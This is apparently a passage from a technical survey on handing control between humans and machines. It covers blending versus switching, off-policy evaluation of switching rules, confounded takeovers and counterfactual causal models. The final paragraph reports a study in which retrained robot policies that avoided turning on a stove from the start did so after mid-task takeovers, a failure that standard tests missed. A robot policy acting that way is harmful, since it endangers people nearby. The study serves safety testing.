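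Plain switching, or takeover, was competitive with blending. On the real arm, takeover had the highest success rate and the lowest workload, and 6 of the 13 participants ranked it first. In simulation, agreement-based blending received 7 of the 14 first-place rankings and takeover received 6. The significance tests compared each rule with the human or machine alone, so they don't show that one rule is better than another.

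The agreement rule also fails at the pillar. If the human steers 45 degrees to the right and the machine 45 degrees to the left, the commands are at right angles, the weight is 0.5 and the arm goes straight ahead into the pillar. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this risk for both blending rules and note that users can back out by steering against the machine. Takeover can't cause this kind of collision, because the arm follows only the human.

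How much a user gains depends on their skill. On ten altered tasks in simulation, the machine alone succeeded 15.0% of the time and an expert alone 98.8%. With the three rules, the expert succeeded slightly less often, between 92.6% and 97.4% of the time, but needed only 11 to 13 seconds per successful attempt instead of 46.

Another participant, a man with quadriplegia, uses robot arms regularly in research. With SAPS on the real arm, his times were 15.5% shorter and his success rate was the same, but he rated his workload higher, at between 36.7 and 44.2 compared with 27.5 without help. He ranked unassisted control first both in simulation and on the real arm. Zhou and colleagues point to his unusual expertise, and he had no training with SAPS. A single case can't show how common this preference is, but it fits the responses of the three people in the VOSA study. Some participants in an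 earlier study of 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, also valued control above performance. People who depend on such an arm every day may value control as well as speed.

Other recent systems feed the human's command into the model instead of combining it with the model's output. Zhou and colleagues describe Assistron (2026), which identifies the phases of a task where a vision-language-action model needs human help and lets the user's commands guide how the model generates movements. This may avoid implausible averages in the same way as diffusion-based correction. SAPS needs no access to the model's internals, so it works with any model that outputs movements.

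### What a designer gives up either way

Blending makes transitions smoother. If the human commands 2 cm/s and the machine 12 cm/s, a switch changes the arm's speed by 10 cm/s in one step, while raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 over ten steps changes it by 1 cm/s per step. This is useful after a takeover, when a driver's steering is still unsteady. But a gradual transition passes through every intermediate weight, including those that would cause a collision with the pillar, so it should begin only when both controllers plan to go the same way.

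Blending also needs the human throughout the task. Users of SAPS moved the joystick for less than half of each task but had to watch all of it. Blending largely removes the switching cost, but some of the human's control cost remains at every step. Only switching can free the person to do something else for ten minutes.

Responsibility is easier to assign with switching than with blending, because a record of who was in control at each step shows who chose each action. If a wheelchair that blends commands hits the pillar, the human's and the machine's commands were both safe, and neither the human nor the machine chose the wheelchair's path. The rule that combined the commands caused the collision, so investigators might reasonably start with the designer of that rule. They would need a record of both commands and the blending weight at every step.

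People also find it harder to learn what a blended machine does. With switching, they can watch the machine act alone and find out where it fails, but with blending they see only the mixture, which behaves differently as the weight changes. If the machine's sideways command is zero, pushing the joystick fully to the right has 80% of its normal effect when $\alpha$ is 0.2 and 20% when it is 0.8. A user used to pushing hard will overshoot when the machine's weight suddenly drops. People's adjustments also affect the machine, because it infers their goal from their commands. Dragan and Srinivasa list this feedback between prediction and user behaviour among the open challenges for shared control, along with making the robot's behaviour legible.

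Some actions, such as sending an email and deleting it, can't be averaged, so language-model agents can't blend commands this way. Choosing the machine's action with probability $\alpha$ and the human's otherwise would be random switching. Policy shaping can still work with such actions, because it requires only a way to tell which available actions are good and which are close to what the user asked for.

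SAPS blends human and machine commands for moving a robot arm's hand, but it has to switch control of the gripper, which can only be open or closed. After the user changes the gripper's state, the machine can't change it back right away. In simulation, it must first toggle its own gripper command twice, and on the real arm it must wait five seconds. This delay keeps the user and the machine from alternately opening and closing the gripper, which would drop the object.

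## Estimating a switching policy's value from logged runs

Before changing a switching rule, for example by shortening the gripper's delay or calling the driver earlier, a designer needs to know whether the change would lower the total cost. Trying the new rule on a road or in a hospital could injure someone, but the designer may already have thousands of recorded runs made under the current rule. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates the value of one policy from runs made under another. The *logging policy* is the switching policy used in the recorded runs, and the *evaluated policy* is the one the designer is considering.

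### The importance weight

Suppose the log gives the state, the controller, the action and the cost at every step. Under a switching policy $\mu$, the probability of a run $\tau$ is

$$P_\mu(\tau)=p(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{L}\mu(d_t\mid s_t,d_{t-1})\;p_{d_t}(a_t\mid s_t)\;p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

The three factors in the product are the choice of controller, the controller's choice of action and the environment's response. Let $\mu_0$ be the logging policy and $\mu_1$ the evaluated one. If the controllers and the environment behave the same way under both, the last two factors cancel when we divide one probability by the other:

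$$w(\tau)=\frac{P_{\mu_1}(\tau)}{P_{\mu_0}(\tau)}=\prod_{t=1}^{L}\frac{\mu_1(d_t\mid s_t,d_{t-1})}{\mu_0(d_t\mid s_t,d_{t-1})}.$$

This ratio is the run's *importance weight*, $w(\tau)$. A run that is three times as likely under the evaluated policy as under the logging policy gets a weight of three. If $c(\tau)$ is the total cost of a run, the average of $w(\tau)\,c(\tau)$ over the log estimates the evaluated policy's expected cost. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible logs equals the true expected cost.

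The designer therefore needs to know only how likely each policy was to choose the controller who acted, not how people drive or how traffic moves. The cancellation works even if a human drives badly just after a takeover, as long as the logs contain takeovers and the human would react to them the same way under the new policy. It fails if people adapt to the policy itself, for example by looking away from the road for longer because the new policy rarely gives them control.

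The method also requires *overlap*, meaning that the logging policy must have had some chance of making each choice the evaluated policy would make in the same situation. If the logging policy never called the human on an empty road, reweighting the logs cannot show what would have happened if it had.

### Ten coin tosses or two

Suppose a fair coin toss determined whether the human or the machine had control at each of ten steps in the logged runs, and the evaluated policy is deterministic. At each step, the ratio is 2 if the logged controller matches the evaluated policy's choice, and 0 otherwise. A run has a nonzero weight only if all ten choices match, which happens on average once in 1,024 runs. A log of 10,000 runs therefore contains about ten usable ones, each with a weight of 1,024.

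With so few matches, the estimate is very noisy. Even if every run had the same cost, the estimate would typically be off by about a third, because the number of matching runs varies by chance. *Weighted importance sampling* removes this source of noise by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs. Here that gives the plain average of the matching runs, though there are still only ten of them. The weighted estimate is generally biased, but it approaches the right answer as the log grows and is often more stable in practice (Precup, Sutton and Singh, 2000, *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*).

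If the logging policy instead tosses the coin at only two decision points per run, and the winner keeps control until the next toss, a quarter of the runs match. The same log then contains about 2,500 usable runs, each with a weight of 4.

In *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, Guo, Thomas and Brunskill (2017) proved a general version of this result. If two policies choose among the same unchanged options (policies that can run for several steps), only the probabilities of choosing the options remain in the weight. When every option lasts at least $J$ of the $L$ steps, the worst-case variance falls from the order of $2^{L}$ to the order of $2^{L/J}$. They tested this on a simulated taxi that had to fetch and deliver a passenger without observing its exact position. The logging policies picked a random option 30% of the time and the evaluated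 ones 5% of the time. Options that lasted several steps reduced the mean squared error to about a tenth of that with single-step choices, and three-step options had the lowest error.

The designer has to plan for this before recording the runs. Even if the logging policy chose the controller at random with equal probability at every step, an evaluated policy that keeps each controller for five steps would match only one ten-step run in 1,024. This would also burden the people involved, since control would switch an average of 4.5 times per run.

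A second result by Guo and colleagues applies when a manufacturer updates the machine but keeps the switching rule. The probabilities of choosing each controller then cancel, and only the steps on which the machine acted contribute ratios. If the machine acts for three steps per run, evaluating the update is as hard as it would be for a three-step task, however long the run is.

Runs can also be split at a point where the state doesn't depend on earlier choices, such as a robot arm returning to its rest position. In the coin-toss example, a reset after step 5 would leave about 312 matching runs for each half of the task instead of ten for the whole. Earlier choices also must not affect who has control after the reset, because the previous controller is part of the state.

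### Weighting each cost separately

A cost at step 2 can't depend on who acts at step 9. Precup and colleagues used this fact to derive *per-decision importance sampling*, which weights each cost only by the choices made up to that step:

$$\hat J=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\left(\prod_{j=1}^{t}\frac{\mu_1(d_j^{(i)}\mid s_j^{(i)},d_{j-1}^{(i)})}{\mu_0(d_j^{(i)}\mid s_j^{(i)},d_{j-1}^{(i)})}\right)c_t^{(i)}.$$

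The estimate stays unbiased because the later ratios average 1. In the coin-toss log, 5,000 runs now help estimate the cost of step 1 and about 312 the cost of step 5, but still only ten the cost of step 10. The method therefore helps most when the main costs come early, and helps little in the HIV example, where the harm appears at a later visit.

Precup and colleagues compared several estimators on 100 randomly generated decision problems. Weighted importance sampling did much better than the unweighted version. Per-decision weighting worked fairly well in the long run when the logging policy chose evenly between two actions, but was slow when the logging policy mostly chose the action the evaluated policy avoided.

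Surprisingly, the weighted form of the per-decision method did poorly in both cases, probably because its formula divides by the sum of the weights over all steps. If the two policies are identical and there is no discounting, every weight is 1, and the formula gives the average reward per step instead of the total. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by using a version that divides separately at each step.

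### Logs of a person acting alone

Before a machine enters service, the only records may be of a person doing the whole job. If the evaluated policy would have left the human in control at some step, the ratio for that step is 1. Where the machine would have acted, the ratio compares the two controllers' probabilities of the recorded action, as in the offline training stage of Straitouri and colleagues:

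$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi_M(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_H(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

Suppose that in some state the human steers right 50% of the time, goes straight 40% and steers left 10%, while the machine goes straight 80% of the time and steers left 20%. Recorded steps on which the human went straight or steered left get a weight of 2, and those on which the human steered right get 0.

The overlap condition now applies to actions instead of controllers. Suppose the machine steers left a fifth of the time in a state where the human never does. The logs then contain no data on what follows that action, and the estimate silently omits that fifth of the machine's behaviour. An average weight well below 1 is one warning sign.

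Rare actions also make the weights unreliable, because the designer has to estimate the human's probabilities from the log. If the human took an action in 2 of 100 visits to a state, and the machine always takes it, the weight is 50. If the human had taken it in 3 visits, the weight would be about 33, and in 1 visit, 100. The recorded state must also include whatever the human was responding to, or the estimated probabilities will be wrong.

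Suppose a machine would drive all ten steps and always picks the same action in a given state. If the human picks that action 90% of the time, about 3,500 of 10,000 logged runs match the machine's choices at every step. If the human picks it 60% of the time, about 60 do. The estimate is therefore most precise when the machine drives much like the human, which is also when switching makes the least difference.

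Reweighting assumes that the human would drive after a takeover just as they do alone, which the evidence on takeovers makes doubtful.

The switching and control costs in the log are also wrong for the evaluated policy. With the earlier costs of 0.2 for each step of human driving and 0.1 for each switch, a ten-step drive by a human alone has a control cost of 2.0 and no switching cost. Suppose the evaluated policy would have used the machine on steps 1 to 3, the human on steps 4 to 7 and the machine again on steps 8 to 10. The correct total for switching and control is then 4 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.1, or 1.0. For every run, the designer has to calculate these costs from the controllers the evaluated policy would have chosen, and add them to the recorded environment costs before weighting. Straitouri and colleagues do this for control costs only.

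### Fitted models and doubly robust estimates

A designer can avoid reweighting runs by fitting a model of the controllers and the environment to the log and calculating the evaluated policy's cost in that model. Joshi and colleagues evaluate their deferral rules this way. *Fitted-Q evaluation* instead learns the expected future cost of each choice without modelling how states change. Both methods can use all 100,000 steps in the coin-toss log, not just the ten matching runs, so their estimates vary much less than those from reweighting.

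The drawback is that the estimate is biased if the model can't represent how people drive, and more data won't correct this. Jiang and Li warn that the size of the bias is generally hard to determine from the data.

They combine the two approaches in a *doubly robust* estimator. It starts from the model's prediction and uses importance weights to correct the prediction's errors. Write $\hat Q$ for the model's estimate of the cost from step $t$ on when $d_t$ acts, $\hat V$ for its average over the evaluated policy's choices, and $\rho_t$ for the ratio at step $t$. Working backwards from $\hat J_{L+1}=0$,

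$$\hat J_t=\hat V(s_t,d_{t-1})+\rho_t\big[c_t+\hat J_{t+1}-\hat Q(s_t,d_{t-1},d_t)\big].$$

A one-step example shows the effect. A fair coin decided who acted in the logs, and the evaluated policy always picks the human, whose true cost is always 4. Each run gives one of two values, depending on who acted:

| Estimator | Human acted | Machine acted | Average | Standard deviation per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
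| Importance weight only | 8 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Model only, predicting 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Doubly robust, model predicting 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Doubly robust, model predicting 12 | −4 | 12 | 4 | 8 |

The model's prediction for the machine doesn't matter, because the evaluated policy never picks the machine. The estimate from the model alone is always off by 1. The doubly robust estimate is right on average whatever the model predicts, and a fairly good model cuts its standard deviation from 4 to 1. A very bad model makes the estimate noisier than using no model.

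The name "doubly robust" comes from cases where the designer must also estimate the ratios, as with logs of a human alone. With enough data, the estimate is then right if either the ratios or the model is right. To keep the estimate unbiased, the designer must not use the runs being weighted to fit the model or to choose the policy being evaluated. Jiang and Li split the log in two, fit a model on each half, apply it to the other half and average the results, so that every run contributes to the estimate.

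An experiment on Mountain Car, a standard test problem, used 5,000 runs of 100 steps, logged under a policy that chose among three actions at random. The doubly robust estimator was more accurate than both importance sampling and weighted importance sampling in all four comparisons. On a sailing task, weighted importance sampling did as well as the doubly robust estimator in two of four comparisons.

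Doubly robust estimates can still have high variance over long horizons. Jiang and Li prove that if different histories never lead to the same state, no unbiased estimator can have lower variance than theirs does with a perfect model. That minimum still includes the squared importance weights, multiplied by the randomness of the environment. In the coin-toss log, the average squared weight doubles at every step and reaches 512 after nine steps. Reducing the number of random decisions per run may therefore help more than improving the estimator.

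The true value of a policy is unknown for real logs, so a useful check is whether different estimators give similar results. *Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026) compares estimators for policies that choose questions for students. For one policy learned from a data set called Pix, the estimated improvement over the logging policy was 53% with importance weights, 40% with a doubly robust estimator and 25% with a fitted model. All three estimates favour the new policy, but if it cost more to run, the decision to adopt it could depend on which estimate was used. The comparison covers only single decisions, and according to the paper, an extension to sequences would need substantially more data.

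To act cautiously on such estimates, Jiang and Li suggest keeping the current policy unless the lower confidence bound on a candidate's value is higher than the current policy's value. In their tests on Mountain Car, this rule accepted good policies more readily with doubly robust estimates than with importance sampling. When they deliberately supplied bad candidates, the rule was about as safe with either estimator.

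### When the log comes from a fixed threshold

Many of the triggers described earlier are fixed rules. For example, an agent may call a person whenever its uncertainty score exceeds 0.5. Suppose the designer wants to know whether a threshold of 0.4 would be better. The two rules differ only for scores between 0.4 and 0.5, and no person ever acts in that range in the logged runs, so computing the importance weight would mean dividing by zero. Logging more runs under the same rule doesn't help, and a fitted model would have to extrapolate from what people did at higher scores.

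Narita, Okumura and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies*, offer a partial remedy. Cases with scores of 0.49 and 0.51 are almost alike, but the machine handled one and a person the other. Their method looks at a small neighbourhood around each case and calculates how often the logging policy would choose each option there. Far from the threshold the answer is always 0 or 1, but close to it both options occur. The method uses those cases to estimate $\beta$, the difference in expected cost between the person and the machine. With two controllers, the estimate for the new policy is

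$$J(\mu_1)=J(\mu_0)+\beta\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mu_1(H\mid x)-\mu_0(H\mid x)\big],$$

where $x$ describes the case and the expectation is the change in the share of cases that go to the person. If people lower the cost by 1.5 near the threshold and 10% of cases have scores between 0.4 and 0.5, the new threshold should lower the average cost by 0.15.

This calculation assumes that the person's advantage is the same at every score. That is unlikely here, because the machine should do better when it is less uncertain. If the advantage shrinks steadily to zero at a score of 0.4, and scores are spread evenly over the range, the true improvement is half the calculated one. Narita and colleagues acknowledge that without this assumption, their method estimates the difference only at the boundary. That is enough to judge a small shift of the threshold but not a large one.

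They applied the method to Mercari, an online marketplace that used a fixed rule to decide which customers would receive a coupon. The method predicted that sending coupons to more customers would raise revenue by more than the coupons cost. It evaluates single decisions, such as whether to send a customer a coupon. It could be used for a handoff that can occur at only one point in a run, with the cost of the rest of the run as the outcome. It doesn't cover runs where the score can cross the threshold at any step, because each handoff changes the states and scores that follow.

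A designer who can still influence what goes into the log can do better by adding some randomness near the threshold. Suppose the agent calls a person in 10% of cases with scores between 0.4 and 0.5. The designer then gives each of these calls a weight of 10 when evaluating the lower threshold. If the current threshold is about right, the two controllers perform about equally well on average in this range, so the extra calls do little harm. The system has to record the probability of each choice along with the choice itself.

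Randomising independently at every step brings back the coin-toss problem. Suppose each step uses a threshold of 0.4 with probability one tenth and 0.5 otherwise. Among runs with three scores between 0.4 and 0.5, only one in 1,000 then matches the lower threshold throughout. Drawing the threshold once per run, with the same probabilities, is more efficient. Then 1,000 of 10,000 runs follow the lower threshold from start to finish, however many scores fall in that range. This is in effect a small randomised trial, and it works well only for thresholds at or near those the designer chose in advance.

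### Few applications to human-machine teams

Researchers have rarely applied these methods to switching between people and machines. One recent exception is *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation* (Singh, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026). Participants had to track a target, watch gauges, manage fuel and answer radio calls all at once, and an agent could choose when to take over one of these tasks. The researchers used logs from nine people to train several versions of the agent, each given different information about the situation, and used fitted-Q evaluation to help choose among them.

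Nineteen other people then worked with a rule-based agent in one session and a learned agent in another. The learned agent was either the one chosen from the logs or a version that continued to learn. With the agent chosen from the logs, people tracked the target more accurately than with the rule-based agent (an average error of 24.1 pixels versus 26.2) and responded faster to the gauges (9.1 seconds versus 12.4), but they failed at fuel management almost twice as often (10.2% versus 5.4%). The study can't show how accurate the estimates were, because Singh and colleagues used them to design the learned agent, not to predict how it would compare with the rule-based one.

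A separate test on a simulated moon landing is more informative about accuracy. Three policies trained from logs had true values of −211, −9 and 119. Importance sampling estimated them at 59, 65 and 68, and fitted-Q evaluation at 9,229, 9,241 and 9,247. Both methods ranked these three correctly, but their estimates were far off. Importance sampling also ranked a policy from another group below the policy worth −9, because it estimated that policy's value at 63 when the true value was 139. A designer can't use estimates like these to judge whether an improvement is worth a person's time.

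*Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) instead proposes collecting the missing data. An organisation whose staff and AI agents work on tasks together sees only the joint result, not what either would have achieved alone. The paper proposes a method for choosing which tasks to repeat with only a human or only the agent, to establish as reliably as possible on a limited budget whether the joint workflow beats both alternatives. This requires tasks that can be repeated from the same starting point, which is possible when reading a scan or programming from a saved set of files, but not when driving through traffic.

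## What would have happened if control had not passed

Off-policy evaluation estimates the average cost of a switching policy over many runs. After an accident, people usually ask about a single run, such as whether a car that crashed after the driver took over would have crashed anyway. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, point out that malpractice law involves the same kind of question, since a patient has to show that the injury would not have occurred without the doctor's breach of the standard of care. An average can't settle such a case, because a switching policy that prevents many crashes may still cause a few.

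Both kinds of question become harder when people take over because of something the log doesn't record.

### Takeovers that look harmful

Suppose a manufacturer has logs of 1,000 driving segments. In 200 of them there is a hazard that the driver can see but the log omits, such as a pedestrian whom the sensors missed. In a hazard, the machine crashes 50% of the time and the human 10%. Elsewhere, both crash 1% of the time. The human takes over in 90% of the hazards and in 5% of the other segments. The expected numbers are:

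| | Hazard | No hazard | Total | Crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human takes over | 180 segments, 18 crashes | 40 segments, 0.4 crashes | 220 segments, 18.4 crashes | 8.4% |
| Machine keeps control | 20 segments, 10 crashes | 760 segments, 7.6 crashes | 780 segments, 17.6 crashes | 2.3% |

If the machine had kept control throughout, the expected number of crashes would have been 108 instead of 36. But the manufacturer sees only the last two columns, in which crashes are almost four times as common after a takeover. This comparison is *confounded* because the hazard affects both who drives and whether the car crashes, and the human gets most of the dangerous segments.

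Importance weights don't correct this, because they depend on the recorded state. People take over 90% of the time in hazards, but the log doesn't record hazards, so the weights can use only the overall rate of 22%. Reweighting would give an estimate of 23 crashes if the machine always drove, when the true figure is 108, and 84 if the human always drove, when the true figure is 28. A longer log would reduce the random error in these estimates but not the bias.

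Recording the hazard or choosing at random whether the human or the machine drives would solve the problem. But on a real road, random assignment would sometimes keep the human from taking over when a pedestrian is in the way.

### Bounds on hidden influence

A designer who can't record the hazard can still ask how strong its influence would have to be to change the conclusion. Gao and Yin (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning*, do this for a system that sends each case to a person or an algorithm. Let $\tilde p$ be the probability of the recorded choice given the recorded facts, and $p$ its probability given the hidden facts as well. They assume that the odds differ by at most a factor of $\Gamma$:

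$$\frac{1}{\Gamma}\;\le\;\frac{p/(1-p)}{\tilde p/(1-\tilde p)}\;\le\;\Gamma.$$

If $\Gamma$ is 1, nothing hidden affects the choice. Otherwise, the correct weight of each case is unknown but lies between $1+(\tilde W-1)/\Gamma$ and $1+\Gamma(\tilde W-1)$, where $\tilde W=1/\tilde p$. Giving crashes the largest weights and safe segments the smallest produces the highest crash rate that fits the log, and the reverse produces the lowest. In the driving example, the estimated crash rate for the machine driving alone has these limits:

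| $\Gamma$ | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 7.9% |
| 32 | 0.2% | 18.7% |

The hidden influence in this example corresponds to a $\Gamma$ of about 32, because the odds of a takeover are 9 in a hazard and 0.28 on average. At that value, the range includes the true rate of 10.8% but is too wide to be useful.

It can still support a decision. The crash rate with takeovers is the average in the log, 3.6%. A cautious designer removes takeovers only if the machine's worst-case crash rate is lower than that, which is true only up to a $\Gamma$ of about 2.8. The designer can therefore make the right decision, to keep the takeovers, even with a $\Gamma$ far below the true one. But with $\Gamma$ set at 2, the worst-case rate would be 3.1%, and the designer would wrongly remove them.

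Gao and Yin apply the same caution by choosing the routing rule and the algorithm's policy based on their worst case. In their toy example, lower scores are better. An algorithm appears to score −1.6 and people score −1.2, but the algorithm's true score is −1.0. With $\Gamma$ set to 4, the algorithm's worst-case score is also −1.0, so the method correctly picks the people. Each expert can have a separate $\Gamma$, since some have more unrecorded information than others.

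The method covers single decisions. In a run with many possible handoffs, the uncertain weights would multiply from step to step, and the range would soon become too wide to support even a cautious decision.

### The intention to take over as evidence

A person's choice also carries information about what prompted it. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) illustrates this with a casino that has two slot machines. Which machine a gambler prefers depends on whether the gambler is drunk and whether the machines are blinking, and the casino has set the payouts to exploit this. Gamblers who follow their inclination win 15% of the time. The paper's payouts imply that gamblers who chose by coin flip would win 30% of the time. But a gambler who notices which machine they are about to play and switches to the other wins 45% of the time.

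The gambler doesn't have to know why the inclination is bad. The rule is to choose the action $x$ with the highest expected reward among cases in which the person intended $x'$:

$$\pi^*(x')=\arg\max_x\;\mathbb{E}\big[Y_{x}\mid X=x'\big].$$

Here $Y_x$ is the reward that action $x$ would bring, and $X$ is the intended action. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the best rule of this kind is never worse than the best rule that ignores the intention. If nothing hidden affects both the intention and the reward, the two rules are equally good.

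For a car, the system would record that the driver has reached for the wheel before deciding who gets control. The crash rates in the driving example are then:

| | Machine drives | Human drives |
|---|---|---|
| Human wants to take over | 41.1% | 8.4% |
| Human doesn't want to | 2.3% | 1.2% |

The ordinary log contains only the 8.4% and the 2.3%. To fill in the other two rates, researchers must record the intention and then choose the driver at random, which they could do safely in a driving simulator. The top row shows that takeovers prevent about four in five crashes in those segments. In the bottom row, the human would do better by only about one percentage point, and that improvement may not justify the effort of driving.

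If the designer randomised control without recording the intention, they would learn only the average crash rates, 10.8% for the machine and 2.8% for the human. Those averages would favour having the human drive all the time. With the intention recorded, the designer can see that human driving in 22% of segments is enough to bring the crash rate down to 3.6%.

Asking for an intention at every step would take up the person's attention, so Bareinboim and colleagues also consider hybrid policies, which combine human input with autonomous action. Their planning algorithm looks for the best policy under a limit on how often the system may use the human's input. For tasks with many steps, they assume that the hidden factors at each step are independent of those at earlier steps. Fog that lasts for ten minutes would violate this assumption unless the state included it. People might also reach for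 the wheel more or less readily once they knew the system could refuse.

### Replaying one run with the same chance events

Even these four rates don't determine what would have happened in one particular segment. For that, researchers use a *structural causal model*. It writes each event as a fixed function of its causes and a *noise variable*, which stands for everything left to chance. Answering a question about one run takes three steps:

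1. Infer which values of the noise variables fit what happened.
2. Change the controller.
3. Recalculate the run with the same noise.

The answer depends on how the noise works, and data can't determine this. Take the 180 takeovers in hazards. The human crashed in 18 of them, and the machine would have crashed in 90. Three different models fit these numbers equally well:

| Relation between the two controllers' crashes | Crashes that takeovers prevented | Crashes that takeovers caused | Chance that the machine would have crashed too, if the human did |
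|---|---|---|---|
| Any hazard that defeats the human also defeats the machine | 72 | 0 | 100% |
| The crashes are independent | 81 | 9 | 50% |
| No hazard defeats both | 90 | 18 | 0% |

Takeovers prevent a net 72 crashes in all three models. But a court would reach opposite conclusions about whether the takeover caused a particular crash, depending on whether it used the top or bottom row. A randomised trial of any size couldn't show which row is right, because only one controller drives each segment.

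An answer therefore requires an assumption. Oberst and Sontag propose *counterfactual stability*, under which a different action can change the outcome from $i$ to $j$ only if it raises the probability of $j$ by a larger factor than that of $i$. They then introduce a model that satisfies it, the Gumbel-max model. Each possible outcome $j$ gets a random bonus $g_j$ from a standard distribution, the Gumbel distribution, and the outcome with the highest total occurs:

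$$Y=\arg\max_j\{\log P(Y=j\mid x)+g_j\}.$$

Suppose the bonuses in one hazard are 1.0 for a crash and 0.2 for no crash. The human's totals are then −1.30 for a crash and 0.09 for no crash, so the car is safe. With the same bonuses, the machine's totals are 0.31 and −0.49, so the car crashes. When a human takes over in a hazard and doesn't crash, there is a 44% chance that the machine would have crashed, averaged over all the bonuses consistent with that outcome.

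Under the model, if a crash follows a takeover, the machine would always have crashed too, as in the top row of the table. This assumption is convenient for an investigator who wants a definite answer, but it rules out cases the investigator may need to check, such as a driver who has just looked up from a phone and crashes in a situation the machine would have handled.

Oberst and Sontag use their model more modestly, to choose which cases experts should review. They simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, under a nearly optimal treatment policy. They then hid each patient's blood glucose and diabetes status and trained a new policy on the remaining data. The new policy scored higher than the original under both weighted importance sampling and a fitted model, although it was much worse. The counterfactual estimates were just as optimistic on average.

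But the model also identified the patients, about 10% of the 1,000, who had died but by its estimate would most likely have lived under the new policy. In one such case, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The model had no glucose data, but a doctor with the full chart could see the mistake. The confounding remained, but the method picked out cases where an expert could find it.

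### Effects that pass through the other controller

When a person and a machine keep working together, changing one controller's action also changes what the other does later. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) studies an AI that recommends a treatment at each step and a clinician who can override it. Suppose the patient dies and, according to a structural model, a different recommendation would have saved them. The other treatment may have been better, or it may have been just as bad but prompted the clinician to step in.

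To separate these possibilities, they calculate how much of the effect passes through the clinician:

1. Infer the noise from the recorded run.
2. Rerun it with the other recommendation, and note what the clinician does from then on.
3. Rerun it with the AI's original recommendations throughout, but have the clinician act as in step 2.

The *clinician-specific effect* is the change in the patient's chance of survival between the recorded run and step 3. Fixing the AI's later actions in step 2 would give a different result, because the clinician would then be reacting to an AI that doesn't respond to them.

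In a version of the sepsis simulation that lasts up to 20 rounds, Triantafyllou and colleagues looked for single changes that would have raised the chance of avoiding a patient's death by at least 80 percentage points. They found 9,197 such changes across runs with different levels of trust in the AI. The average clinician-specific effect fell as trust rose and reached zero when the clinician never overrode the AI. At a fairly high trust level of 0.6, almost 40% of the changes to the AI's recommendations still had a clinician-specific effect above 75 percentage points. An auditor who credited these effects to the treatments would have misjudged the AI. The clinician was also a program, so the pattern partly reflects how the researchers defined trust.

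Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, apply this to a single override. At step 10 of one failed run, the clinician accepted the AI's advice to use mechanical ventilation. Had the clinician chosen vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) instead, treatment would have had an 82% chance of success. About 46% of that effect comes from the different choices the AI and the clinician would have made afterwards, and the rest from the override's influence on the patient's condition. Someone deciding whether to alert the clinician at step 10 should count both parts. But the first part could shrink if the clinician later stopped overriding the AI.

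These calculations also need an assumption about noise. Both studies use *noise monotonicity*, which requires ordering the possible outcomes so that a higher noise value never leads to a lower outcome. The choice of order can change the answer. In an example by Oberst and Sontag, four outcomes have probabilities of 0.25, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20 under one action and 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50 under another. Outcome 2 occurred under the first action. The second action would have led to outcome 3 if the outcomes are ordered 1, 2, 3, 4, but to outcome 4 if they are ordered 1, 2, 4, 3. Counterfactual stability excludes outcome 3, because the second action makes outcome 3 less likely while leaving the probability of outcome 2 unchanged.

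Triantafyllou and colleagues deliberately used wrong orders in a test where they knew the right one, and some produced large errors. But the main patterns in the sepsis simulation held under five other orders chosen at random. Averages over many runs may therefore be fairly reliable even when the answer for one patient is not.

### Simulating the rest of a drive

Makers of automated cars can use a more detailed model, their own driving simulator. For a 2020 report on its driving around Phoenix, Waymo simulated what would have happened if its trained operators had not disengaged the automation. It reported 47 collisions and minor contacts, 18 real and 29 simulated. Leaving out the simulated ones would have made the software look safer than it was, because the operators had successfully taken over in those cases.

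To estimate what would have happened without the takeover, a simulation starts from the recorded scene at that moment and lets the software keep driving. The recording becomes less and less useful from then on, because it shows people reacting to the human driver. If a pedestrian stepped back because the human driver honked, replaying the pedestrian's recorded movements would make the software look safe when it might have hit them. The simulator therefore has to model how other people would have reacted to the software.

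Re-simulation also can't include a hazard that the sensors missed. In the driving example, simulating the 220 takeovers without their hidden hazards would produce about 2 crashes, although the machine would have had about 90. Most of the takeovers would then look unnecessary. Re-simulation works best when the software detected the danger but responded badly.

Waymo's later safety studies mainly use trips with nobody at the wheel, and compare the crashes on those trips with those of human drivers. This avoids having to guess which crashes operators prevented. But the comparison measures how safe the machine is on average, so it can't show whether a given takeover was necessary.

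### Running both controllers from a saved state

For some tasks, researchers can save the complete state at the moment of the handoff, let one controller continue, then restore the state and let the other continue. This *branching* avoids confounding because both controllers start with the same hazards, including any missing from the log.

For the software handoffs described earlier, Li and colleagues restored each workspace by rerunning the recorded commands in a fresh container, an isolated copy of the computing environment. This works only if the commands have the same effects the second time. A command that downloads the latest version of a library, for instance, may install a different version a month later. Comparing the new outputs with the recorded ones would reveal many such differences.

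In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a policy trained not to perform a task would also stop that task once it was under way. They used branching on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms. The original policy began the task, and the retrained policies took over from the same saved states, either early or midway. Some retrained policies that never turned on a stove when they started from the beginning did so in nearly every run after an early takeover and in every run after a midway one. Tests that started from the beginning had missed this because the policies never reached those states on their own.

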